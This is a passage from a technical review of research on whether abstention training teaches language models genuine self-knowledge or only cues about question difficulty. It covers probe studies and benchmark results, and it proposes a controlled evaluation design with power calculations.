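A model may have more than one signal of uncertainty that training could connect to abstaining. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained probes to predict whether models would answer correctly on 16 sets of questions. Each probe defined a direction in the activations, and the directions for different sets were usually almost perpendicular. A probe trained on one set often did little better than chance on another, though probes carried over better between sets of mathematical word problems, and between sets of factual questions.

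The near-perpendicular directions are little evidence of separate signals, as with Kumaran's two probes. The failure to carry over is stronger evidence, but misplaced cut-offs could explain some of it, because Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends on the cut-off, rather than AUROC.

They also compared Mistral-7B with a version trained with "[IDK]-tuning", which adds an "I don't know" token to the model's vocabulary and continues pre-training with a loss that teaches the model to use the token when it is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues report that the tuning raised the probes' average accuracy, moved the best results to earlier layers, and helped probes trained on one set of questions work on others. They suggest that the tuning merged several kinds of uncertainty into one.

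In their table of results for the best layer on each set, accuracy rose on 7 of the 16 sets and fell on 9, and the average fell slightly, from 68.9% to 67.3%. The two results can both be true if the tuning made the same layers useful for more sets without improving the best result on each. That would support the idea of merging, but not the idea that the model became better at representing its own mistakes.

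The comparison also leaves open whether training created a new signal or connected an existing one to the model's decision to abstain. New probes were fitted to the tuned model, and they could succeed by using either a direction that existed before training or one that training created. Separating these possibilities would have required applying the original model's probes to the tuned model without refitting them.

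### Signals that models fail to use

If training works by connecting an existing signal to abstention, then models without that training should sometimes have the signal but answer anyway. This often happens with questions that nobody could answer. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) gave models impossible problems, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the model's activations separated possible from impossible problems before the model began to answer, but the models often answered the impossible ones anyway. Steering along that direction changed how likely they were to recognise that a problem was invalid, while steering along random directions did not.

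Du and Hu call this a routing failure. The direction was almost perpendicular to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests, so a model's safety training doesn't automatically teach it to decline impossible problems.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the network where the routing fails. For ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they compared the scores of possible first words of the reply:

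margin = (highest score of a word that begins an answer) − (highest score of a word that begins an abstention).

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was zero or positive on 27% of the unanswerable ones. In the median model, about 5% of components accounted for the decision. Those in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and those in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly to change the outcome.

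A small classifier trained on the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate at the decision than the margin was. The models therefore contained information that their decisions didn't reflect, and abstention training could exploit it. But the questions either had no definite answer or lacked a necessary passage, so this information was about the question rather than gaps in the model's own knowledge.

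### Ten updates on one payphone question

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) compared the same signal before and after abstention training in Qwen3 models, which reason in writing before answering. When a problem lacked necessary information, the models often noted this in their reasoning, then assumed a value and gave a confident answer.

The training used a single question, about the cost of a 36-minute call from a payphone. The question gives the price per minute after the sixteenth minute but not the starting price. A frozen copy of the model served as the teacher, with two sentences in its prompt telling it to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if not. The student was the same model without those instructions. At each step of its own responses, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token v by minimising

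Σ p_student(v) × ln[p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)].

This quantity, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student and teacher agree and large when the student assigns high probability to a token the teacher assigns low probability. Li and Gu averaged it over all the tokens in a response. They made ten updates with 32 responses each, without using correct answers or labels.

After this training, the 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 86% of a test set's unanswerable questions, up from 47%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%, and it wrongly abstained on 3% of them. The test set included history and graduate-level science as well as mathematics. When Li and Gu trained another copy on the payphone question with the starting price restored, that copy abstained on 46% of the unanswerable questions, about the same as before training. The improvement therefore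 depended on the missing information, not just on practice with payphone problems.

Li and Gu tested whether the model had learned to detect missing information. They trained probes on its activations before the abstention training and applied them unchanged afterwards. The probes separated answerable from unanswerable problems with an average AUROC of 0.957 before training and 0.955 after. Many of the test problems came in pairs that differed only in whether a piece of information was missing, so the probes could not rely on the topic.

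After training, the model was much less likely to give an unsupported answer when its own reasoning had identified a problem with the question. An automatic judge read the written reasoning for 404 unanswerable questions without seeing the final answers. Before training, the reasoning identified the problem in 316 cases, and the model still gave an unsupported answer in 135 of those (42.7%). After training, the reasoning identified the problem in 356 cases, and the model gave an unsupported answer in 16 of those (4.5%).

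Training also raised the share of questions with a diagnosis from 78% to 88%. If only the override rate had changed, the model would have avoided an unsupported answer after about 302 diagnoses, compared with 181 before training and 340 after it. The drop in overriding accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement, and the rest came from noting missing information more often. The probes suggest that in many of those extra cases the model could already detect the problem before training but didn't write it down.

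This is strong evidence that training can connect an existing signal to abstention. But ten small updates left little room to build a new one. The activations before and after training were almost identical (similarity 0.990 out of 1), so it is unsurprising that the old probes still worked. Thousands of reinforcement learning updates could change the model much more. Li and Gu also didn't remove the probe's direction from the trained model, so the model may rely on related information elsewhere in its activations.

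Whether a question is missing a price depends only on the question, so the right response is the same for every model, as with the fixed labels in SelfAware. The training changed the model's internals but didn't require self-knowledge.

As a side effect of longer training, the models increasingly abstained on difficult science questions that did have answers. Li and Gu suggest that real gaps in knowledge resemble missing information. If so, the new connection may also respond to a signal of the model's own ignorance. Researchers could test this by checking whether the extra abstentions fall on questions the model gets wrong when forced to answer, after controlling for difficulty.

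### Signs that training can build something new

In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) found signs that fine-tuning builds a new classifier. They compared two ways of judging whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. One used a fixed direction, calculated as the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's average activations for passages that did and passages that did not. The other fine-tuned the model using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

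The fine-tuned model was right 91% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, and the fixed direction was right 83% of the time. On other datasets, the fine-tuned model fell to 69%, slightly below the original model when simply asked, while the direction scored 80%. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned features of each dataset that the direction didn't contain. But the comparison favoured the direction, because the researchers reset its cut-off for each new dataset and left the fine-tuned model as it was. Some of the fine-tuned model's 22-point loss could therefore be due to a shifted cut-off.

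The type of training may matter too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added the direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. In Gemma 3 27B, some features promote the answer "no" by default, and others suppress those features when they detect a disturbance. This resembles the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Gemma's circuit was absent from the base model.

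The researchers tested successive versions of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, to see when the ability appeared. It appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, but not after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example replies. Abstention training with R-Tuning uses only example replies, so it might connect signals without building such a circuit, while preference training might build one. This is a guess, because detecting a disturbance in its activations is very different for a model from knowing whether it has learned a fact.

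In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which trivia questions a model would get right, then used it to choose examples for abstention training. They kept the quarter of the questions farthest from the probe's dividing line, where its predictions were most confident. Their main measure combines how well a model answers questions it knows with how well it declines those it doesn't.

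| Training examples | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, labels from the answer key | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Labels from the probe, no selection | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| Labels from the probe, most confident quarter | 77.1 | 77.6 |

If training mainly connects an existing signal, labels from that signal should be easier to learn than labels from an answer key. The table supports this idea only weakly. Using the probe's labels without selecting examples helped one model and hurt the other, so most of the gain came from dropping the borderline questions. Those questions probably include lucky guesses, which would also make a new classifier harder to train. The confident examples may also be mostly very famous or very obscure facts. An and colleagues could have tested this by choosing the examples with a probe on another model's activations.

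### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers need to compare the same model before and after abstention training to tell whether training builds a new signal of correctness or connects an existing one to the decision to abstain. They could train a probe on the original model's activations to predict whether its answers are correct when it has to answer every question, then apply the probe unchanged to the trained model. If training connected the existing signal, the probe should predict when the trained model abstains. A new probe fitted to the trained model may predict abstention better whether or not training built a new signal, because activations late in the network also contain the decision to abstain.

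Researchers would then have to show that the trained model uses the old direction. Removing it from the activations should make the model worse at choosing which questions to decline, while removing a random direction should not. A change in how often the model abstains isn't enough evidence, since Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma 3 27B's abstention rate largely by shifting its threshold. Researchers should also collect new forced answers after removing the direction, in case the removal affects what the model can recall.

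Neither test shows whether the signal is self-knowledge. To find out, researchers need to compare several models on questions of equal difficulty, with difficulty estimated from a separate panel. If the signal tracks fame, it should rank the questions in much the same order in every model, but if it tracks each model's own memory, the order should vary with which questions each model can answer.

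| What training did | Effect of removing the old direction | The signal on equally difficult questions |
|---|---|---|
| Connected a signal of fame | The model chooses worse | Similar in every model |
| Connected a signal of the model's own memory | The model chooses worse | Differs with what each model knows |
| Built a classifier for types of question | Little change | Similar for models trained on the same labels |
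| Built a classifier that uses the model's own memory | Little change | Differs with what each model knows |

In the last two rows, the signal is the direction that training created. A classifier for question types could also differ between models if each model learned from its own mistakes, so the questions should have the same topic and form.

The comparison should also include different facts about the same person. Suppose one model has learned a minor poet's birthplace but not their birth year, and another has learned the reverse. Both models recognise the name, and the poet's fame is the same for both. A signal of familiarity with the poet would be the same for both questions, so only a signal about the particular fact could lead each model to answer one and decline the other.

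## Whether trained abstention carries over to new questions and conditions

Trained abstention that survives a change of topic, format or prompt seems to favour self-knowledge, while a breakdown seems to favour learned cues about questions. A model that has only learned to decline questions about minor politicians has no cue for which chemistry questions to decline, but one that uses an internal sign of whether it knows an answer could use the same sign in both subjects.

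How well abstention carries over to new questions doesn't reliably show whether a model learned self-knowledge or question difficulty. A model that relies on cues to difficulty can still abstain well on new questions, because some cues, such as an obscure name, carry over well. A model with a good internal signal can also abstain badly on new questions if training set its cut-off for abstaining in the wrong place for them.

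### R-Tuning and the "meta-skill" claim

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues concluded from their R-Tuning experiments that refusal is a "meta-skill", which a model can learn on some tasks and apply to others. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, the question-answering part of HaluEval. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, R-Tuning raised average precision from 72.1% to 73.9% at 3 billion parameters, from 76.2% to 77.2% at 7 billion, and from 75.7% to 80.4% at 13 billion.

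Most of these gains are small. The sixth dataset was also not very new, because HaluEval's developers took its questions from HotpotQA, one of the five training sets and the one on which R-Tuning helped most. On held-out questions from the five training sets, R-Tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in 6 of 15 comparisons.

In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues trained models on about half the domains in ParaRel, or half the subjects in MMLU, and tested them on the rest. For the version that replaces uncertain answers with "I don't know" phrases, they published how often each trained model answered, how often the original model was right on the questions the trained model answered, and how often the original model was right overall. The table shows estimates, based on these figures, of how well the trained models' refusals separated questions the original model got right from those it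 got wrong. As before, the estimates assume two bell curves of equal width.

| Model size | ParaRel, trained domains | ParaRel, new domains | MMLU, trained subjects | MMLU, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 7 billion | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 13 billion | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

On ParaRel, the refusals became much less accurate in new domains. Seo and colleagues found a similar drop, from 0.89 to 0.70, when they tested a probe on new ParaRel domains. Both results suggest that much of the original accuracy came from recognising domains. But the scores stayed well above 0.5, and the largest model's score fell the least. On MMLU, the scores barely fell, though they were already low in the original domains.

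The ability that carried over could be self-knowledge or a general sense of which facts are obscure. Zhang and colleagues' data are evidence for the second. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo each training question five times and measured how much its answers varied. In 13 of 15 combinations of dataset and model, its answers varied more on the questions that the smaller model had got wrong. The "uncertain" label therefore tended to mark questions that were hard for another model too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that R-Tuning teaches a model to tell easy questions from difficult ones. That skill could carry over to new tasks without self-knowledge.

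### A good signal with the wrong cut-off

Abstention can fail to carry over even when the signal behind it is sound. Suppose a hypothetical model has an internal score that averages 1 on trivia questions it can answer and −1 on those it can't, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Training teaches it to answer whenever the score is above 0, so it answers 84% of the questions it knows and 16% of those it doesn't.

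Now the model takes a medical exam, where unfamiliar wording lowers every score by 1.5. With the same cut-off, it answers only 31% of the questions it knows. The AUROC is still 0.92, and lowering the cut-off to −1.5 would restore the original performance, even though abstention appears to have collapsed.

Abstention learned through R-Tuning may not carry over fully to new domains. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 44% of questions from familiar ParaRel domains but only 28% of those from new ones, although the original model's accuracy was almost the same on both (38% and 34%). The P(IK) score of Kadavath and colleagues also carried over only partly. It still helped to predict success on new kinds of task, but it was poorly calibrated there, so a cut-off chosen on the old tasks would have been wrong for the new ones.

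### Questions nobody can answer

Every model should decline a question with no definite answer, such as "What is a happy life?", and can recognise one by reading it. Questions that only some models can answer are a better test of self-knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on unanswerable questions, such as how long an invented creature called the Leogoteo lives in the wild. Their 7-billion-parameter model with replaced answers declined at least 97% of them, compared with 18–35% for ordinary fine-tuning, but a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. Models trained the same way also declined 72% of the answerable questions from new ParaRel domains and 87% of those from new MMLU subjects.

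Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, built a benchmark that includes questions with no unique answer and questions that have one but are beyond the model. They tested ordinary models, which could answer or choose a label, "Data Uncertain" for the first kind of question and "Model Uncertain" for the second. On factual questions, all 18 models and variants scored better with "Data Uncertain" than with "Model Uncertain". Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 with "Data Uncertain" and 29 with "Model Uncertain", and Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, scored 70 and 4. On mathematics, 6 of the 18 did better with "Model Uncertain".

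The "Model Uncertain" score has a serious gap because it leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. It covers only unanswerable questions and answerable ones the model failed, so a model that called every answerable question too hard would get full marks. The score measures whether a model can tell a hard question from a faulty one, which doesn't require it to know which hard questions it can answer.

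Ren and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen3 models on rewritten mathematics problems. They report that the models got better at using both labels on factual questions as well, with no loss of accuracy. But before this training, Qwen3-8B got only about 5% of the factual questions right, so it could have declined nearly all of them with almost no loss of accuracy. The transfer from mathematics to facts may therefore not show that the models learned to judge their own limits, which would be impressive.

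### Adding an "Unknown" option

A small change to the prompt can also change how often a model abstains. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic questions in which a conclusion was either true or false. The researchers had not trained the models to abstain. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 35% of the time, and average accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Adding the same option to multiple-choice questions with four answers had little effect.

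Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right. When asked why they had abstained, they chose "objectively unanswerable" over their own inability in at least 94.6% of cases. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model wrote that it was using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

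These results show that the format of a question strongly affects abstention, but Ling and colleagues go too far in saying that the models could answer the questions they declined. Guessing gets half of all two-choice questions right. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66,

so k is 0.32. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the abstentions were on questions the models couldn't solve. The models were also right on about 91% of the questions they still answered, compared with 79% overall without the extra option, so their abstentions did track their mistakes to some extent.

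In this kind of logic problem, "Unknown" means that the premises don't settle the conclusion. A model that chooses it may be giving a wrong answer about the logic rather than admitting ignorance. It would then make sense for the model to cite the question as the reason for its answer.

Ling and colleagues suggest a cause in how models are trained. Some training examples may teach a model to decline questions that have no answer, and others to decline questions that are too hard for it. The model gives the same reply and receives the same reward in both cases, so training does little to teach it the difference. It may then treat its failure to solve a problem as evidence that the problem has no solution.

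### Abstention-trained models on Minecraft questions

In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested three abstention-trained models under conditions that differed from their training. The benchmark has 700 questions about the video game Minecraft that can be answered from old wiki pages, and 300 about features added later, such as copper horse armour. Each model received five passages from the old pages with every question, and could also answer from memory. For the 300 questions about later features, the right response was to say that the information was missing.

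Two of the models, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, had learned to answer only from supplied documents. The third, Abstain-R1 3B, had learned to say "I don't know" through reinforcement learning without documents. Thakur and colleagues ran it with its own prompt template. The table compares each model with the Qwen2.5 model it came from. The two approximate figures are calculated from the published accuracies.

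| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 2% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 4% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with Abstain-R1's template | 75.7% | 24.1% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that abstention training moved the models along a trade-off between declining unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, without improving the trade-off. For the Trust-Align models, this looks like a shift in the threshold for answering. Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, with 52.2% accuracy on those it attempted, barely above the original model's 50.3%. The original model had scored 43% on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, which implies about 57% on the rest, so the trained model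 was only slightly more likely to decline questions the original model got wrong.

Missing passages explain few of these refusals. The search found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions and missed it for only about 63 questions.

In Abstain-R1, by contrast, training did more than shift the threshold for abstaining. Much of the apparent gain came from the template, which on its own made the untrained model decline 75.7% of the unanswerable questions. Training raised that figure by 12 percentage points and refusals of answerable questions by only about 3. Thakur and colleagues' general conclusion understates this improvement. They based their trade-off on the best results of many different models. To test whether training improved a model's judgement, they would have had to vary the original model's threshold and compare the results with the trained model's.

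Even a clear improvement on this benchmark would not show self-knowledge. No model should have known about the newer features, and the passages didn't mention them, so every model should have declined the same 300 questions. Abstain-R1 may have gotten better at noticing that a passage lacks the answer, which an outside reader could also notice.

### Training that rewards reasoning

Training for another purpose can weaken abstention. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. None of the models had been trained specifically to abstain. Their benchmark, *AbstentionBench*, combines 20 datasets that include questions calling for abstention, such as those that rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or lack a necessary detail. The reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of these questions on average.

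The loss extended to mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning models had trained for. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed information from a problem, these models often made it up. Letting one model reason longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Their written reasoning often included doubts before a confident final answer. Li and Gu later reduced this failure with ten training updates.

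This suggests that the reasoning models could still detect many of the problems but had become less likely to abstain when they did. Training that rewards only correct answers would have this effect, because it never rewards abstaining. So a fall in abstention under new conditions doesn't show that the original abstention relied on superficial cues. A shift in the threshold for abstaining could again explain the fall, since Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measured the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

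Thakur and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models. When the models had no documents, switching on reasoning reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and increased it in none. More than half of the lost abstentions became claims that the item in the question didn't exist. When the models had documents, the average effect was close to zero.

### Adding information to the prompt

P(IK) rises when the prompt contains a relevant source or hint. This rules out the simplest version of the question-difficulty view, in which a model gives every question on a topic the same score regardless of what else the prompt contains. It isn't evidence of privileged access, though, because an observer can also read the prompt.

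A more demanding test adds text on the right subject that doesn't contain the answer. The score should hardly change if it tracks what the model can answer. Thakur and colleagues ran similar experiments on 11 models without special abstention training. Correct abstention fell from 57% to 52% when the models received ten passages instead of five, although the extra passages didn't contain the answers. Each question also opened with a short scene from the game, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. Removing the scene raised correct abstention from 51% to 57% across ten models, and every model improved.

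Familiar but unhelpful text therefore made the models more likely to answer. P(IK) might respond in the same way, and part of its rise would then reflect familiarity with the material rather than having the answer. But the first five passages raised correct abstention among the 11 models from 12% to 57%, perhaps because a model given documents searches them for the answer and detects that it is missing.

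### Learning from the model's own doubt

If abstention training connects an existing internal signal to the words "I don't know", that signal should be able to replace the answer key in choosing which questions a model is trained to abstain on. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tried this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer factual questions and calculated the average log-probability it gave to the words of its answer. They then fine-tuned it to say "I'm not sure" on the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its original answer on the others. For comparison, they trained copies to abstain on the questions the original model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning.

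The two methods gave similar results. For Llama 3.1 8B, 44.5% of answers were wrong before training, 14.9% after training on correctness and 16.4% after training on doubt. The model trained on doubt answered only 38% of the questions, so it gave about 32 correct answers per hundred questions, compared with about 55 before. It also kept making the mistakes it was confident about, because it was trained to repeat them.

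Asaria and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between the methods for any of the six models, but some comparisons were weak. Qwen3-1.7B answered only 8% of the 700 test questions, or about 56, so the statistical test could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

Training on doubt worked about as well as training on correctness, which fits the idea that the models already had a useful signal but doesn't show what that signal measured. The models made two to three times as many mistakes about the least popular subjects as about the most popular ones, so low confidence may largely have reflected how obscure the subject was. A fine-tuned model could also have learned to predict its doubt from the wording of the question. The test questions were about new people and things but came from the same two datasets as the training questions, so the same wording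 cues would still have worked.

### Learning when to hand over a problem

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. They labelled each problem by letting the original model try it five times. In reinforcement learning, a choice earned +1 if it matched the label and −1 otherwise. On mathematics, this training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.51 to 0.80 on a measure that averages performance over the two choices. Yang and colleagues report that the skill also carried over to datasets and subjects not used in training.

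A model can learn how often to delegate without learning which problems to delegate. One version of Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and was able to solve 81.8%. But it made the right choice only 79.0% of the time, compared with the 81.8% it would have reached by always choosing to solve. The version trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

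Training can also change the ability the model is supposed to judge. After fine-tuning on the bare labels, Qwen3-1.7B kept only about a tenth of its original performance in mathematics. Yang and colleagues therefore retested each model's problem-solving after training and compared its choices with the new results. In a transfer study that relied on the original labels, lost ability could look like poor judgement.

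A model whose abstention carries over to new questions could still have learned only which questions are difficult. This is especially plausible in mathematics, where Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's activations predicted a model's success as well as its own did. To rule this out, researchers would have to train an outside predictor on the same labels and test it on the same new subjects, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did for models without abstention training. Probes of the models' own activations usually carried over better than text-based classifiers, but they may have learned only which people are famous.

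## An evaluation that could separate the explanations

A decisive test would start with a model trained to abstain, then separately vary the labels it learns from and the facts it knows. Researchers have tried most parts of this design, but no published study appears to have combined them.

### Four sets of labels

Researchers ask one open model perhaps 10,000 training questions and record its answers when it isn't allowed to abstain. They then train four copies of the model to abstain, using the same questions and method for each and varying only the labels.

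| Labels | A question is marked "I don't know" if | What the labels contain |
|---|---|---|
| Own | This model got it wrong | Difficulty, this model's profile and its individual gaps |
| Peer | Another model of equal accuracy got it wrong | Difficulty, the other model's profile and gaps |
| Difficulty | A panel of other models finds it among the hardest | Difficulty only |
| Shuffled | It drew that label when the own labels were shuffled among equally difficult questions | Difficulty, with the noise of real labels |

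Each set of labels should mark the same number of questions for abstention. If the model answers 60% of the questions correctly, every set should mark 40%. The closest published comparison, the label swap in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, lacked this control, so the borrowed labels also made Llama more cautious.

The shuffled set is included because difficulty labels mark every question above some level of difficulty and none below it, which makes them easier to learn than a real record of right and wrong answers. Shuffling keeps the share of failures at each level of difficulty but breaks the link with particular questions. It also changes many labels. If the model gets 90% of easy questions right, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones, shuffling changes 18%, 50% and 18% of the labels in the three groups, or about 29% overall if the groups are equal in size. Using labels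 from a peer that disagrees with the model on 20% of questions changes only 20%. Shuffling among questions with the same topic as well as the same difficulty would make a useful fifth set, because it would preserve the model's profile across topics and difficulty levels and remove only its gaps on particular questions.

The choice of peer also matters. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* compared each model's statements about sentences with the probabilities that it and other models gave those sentences. A model's statements matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more similar, and they matched its own no better than similarity would predict. Labels from a closely related model may therefore work almost as well as a model's own. Using two or three peers, some closely related and some not, would show how much of the result depends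 on similarity.

A tie between the four copies would be ambiguous, because training on any of the four sets of labels could teach the model to use an internal sign that it lacks a fact, as training on Mistral's labels might have done for Llama. Only the results on questions matched for difficulty and topic can show whether the copies all use self-knowledge or have all learned to recognize difficult questions.

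### A baseline and some observers

The evaluation also tests the original model, before any abstention training, with a prompt that allows it to abstain. Any ability this model shows did not come from the training.

An outside text classifier gets the same questions and the model's own labels. One way to check that the classifier is good enough is to add training examples until it stops improving. In *Looking Inward*, GPT-4o learned to predict how Llama 3.1 70B would behave, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, so a shortage of examples probably didn't explain the gap.

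The peer makes another good observer, particularly if researchers train both models on both sets of labels. Let A→B be how well model A predicts model B's results after training on B's labels. Then

self-advantage = ½ × [(A→A − B→A) + (B→B − A→B)].

If A is better at prediction in general, both A→A and A→B rise, and the two increases cancel. When Llama and GPT-4o predicted features of their own replies, such as the second character, the figures in *Looking Inward* give a self-advantage of ½ × [(48.5 − 31.8) + (49.4 − 36.6)], or about 15 percentage points. For success on exam questions, the AUROCs that Xiao and colleagues measured give a self-advantage of about 0.012. The two measures are on different scales, but the second is close to zero.

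Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this crossed design in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They took two models, A and B, with different pre-training data and trained each to predict both models' success on trivia questions. The two predicted A's success about equally well, but B predicted its own success better than A did. The paper describes these results as mixed but encouraging.

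### Measuring knowledge again after training

Abstention training can change which questions a model gets right, so all four copies need new forced answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on trivia rose from 36% to 51% after it was trained to say whether it knew the answer to a question. The training also rewarded correct answers. An and Xu follow the common practice of labeling questions as known or unknown based on the original model's answers. Under these labels, a model that learned an answer during training and then gave it would be marked down for failing to abstain.

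Training may also make a model more like other models. Blandfort and Pawar found this on one of their evaluations of behaviour. After fine-tuning, a model's descriptions of itself became more accurate, but so did a prediction based only on the average of other models. They counted as self-knowledge only the amount by which the first improvement exceeded the second. An abstention study needs the same precaution, so researchers should re-estimate each copy's ability and retrain the outside classifier on that copy's new results for the training questions.

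A copy that has learned to say "I don't know" may keep saying it when told to answer. The evaluation can avoid this by using multiple-choice questions without an abstain option or by blocking the phrase during generation.

Next, researchers measure the probability that each copy will abstain on each test question. They use a separate set of questions to choose a cut-off for each copy, so that all of them decline the same share, say 40%. This makes it fair to compare how many wrong answers each copy avoids, which is what most developers care about. Asaria and colleagues compared two kinds of abstention training at roughly equal coverage (the share of questions answered) and recommend matching it exactly.

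Finally, they group the test questions by difficulty and topic and compute the AUROC using only pairs from the same group. They can also use the same data for the IRT regression and the correlation of surprises.

### How many questions the test needs

The most informative questions are those on which two models of equal accuracy disagree, which made up about 20% of the factual datasets that Ashuach and colleagues used. A test with 10,000 questions would therefore leave about 2,000. Equal accuracy splits them evenly, so the model gets 1,000 right that the comparison model gets wrong, and the reverse for the other 1,000. When an AUROC is close to 0.5, its standard error is about

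√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂)] = √(2,001 / 12,000,000) ≈ 0.013.

Most of the self-probes' advantages on factual questions were between 0.015 and 0.034. A gain of 0.03 is 2.3 standard errors, which is only just significant at the 5% level. A study of this size would miss a real gain of 0.03 about 36% of the time. Raising the chance of detecting it to 80% would take about 14,500 questions.

That calculation compares a single AUROC with 0.5. Comparing two copies adds the error of the second, but they answer the same questions, so much of the error is common to both and cancels. If r is the correlation between the errors, the standard error of the difference is

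0.013 × √[2 × (1 − r)].

With no correlation, the standard error is 0.018, and a gain of 0.03 would be hard to detect. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.008, and the same gain is 3.7 standard errors. Copies of one model should have strongly correlated errors. The outside classifier's errors will probably correlate less with theirs, so comparisons with it need more questions.

Matching questions for difficulty and topic reduces statistical precision only modestly. The standard error rises by 5% with groups of ten questions, half answered correctly and half incorrectly, and by 22% with matched pairs. More precision is lost from groups in which the model gets every question right or every question wrong, because these drop out of the comparison.

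The comparison model should be a third model of similar accuracy, not the peer that supplied the labels. On every question where the peer and the model under test disagree, the peer's label is wrong for the model under test, so using the peer would handicap the copy trained on its labels.

Adding test questions can't remove the variation between training runs. Asaria and colleagues trained each model once per method, and they note that their error bars cover only the choice of test questions. Suppose the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs. With five runs for each set of labels, this variation adds an error of 0.013 to the difference between two sets, more than the 0.008 from the questions.

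### Changing what the model knows

The label comparison can show that abstention follows something particular to the model, but the expected effect is small and the comparison depends on good estimates of difficulty. A more direct test is to teach the model new facts after abstention training. If the model uses its own state to decide when to abstain, it should start answering questions about those facts without further abstention training, whereas a model that relies on difficulty or on a profile should keep abstaining.

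The researchers find 1,000 obscure people whose birthplace and year of birth the model doesn't know. For each person, they toss a coin to choose which of the two facts to teach the model. They teach the facts through ordinary prose rather than question-and-answer pairs, because each pair would also be a new training example of answering instead of abstaining. Then they ask the model about both facts for all 1,000 people, in fixed wording, with and without the option to abstain.

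The coin toss controls for difficulty and topic because each kind of question appears equally often among the taught and untaught facts. It also controls for name familiarity, since each name is equally familiar in both questions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the mechanism that separates known from unknown names could let a model answer questions about its knowledge without examining its own activations.

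The effect should also be easier to detect. Suppose the model declines 90% of questions about untaught facts and 80% of questions about taught ones. With 1,000 questions of each kind, the ten-point difference would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so it would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

*Looking Inward* sets a stricter standard for introspection, under which the observer also gets the model's training data. The evaluation above doesn't meet that standard, because an observer who has read the articles knows which facts the model was taught. To meet it, researchers could stop the teaching early, when the model can recall about half of the facts. They would then check whether the model answers questions about the facts it can recall and declines the rest, and whether a second model trained on the same articles can predict which facts the first can recall. This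 would also detect a model that responds only to having seen a name and a birthplace together.

### Taking facts away

Removing knowledge is harder than adding it. Some unlearning methods train a model to refuse questions about the target fact, which would directly train the behavior being tested. Replacing a fact with a false one isn't removal either, because the model then has a definite answer, and its internal state may contain nothing that distinguishes that answer from a true one.

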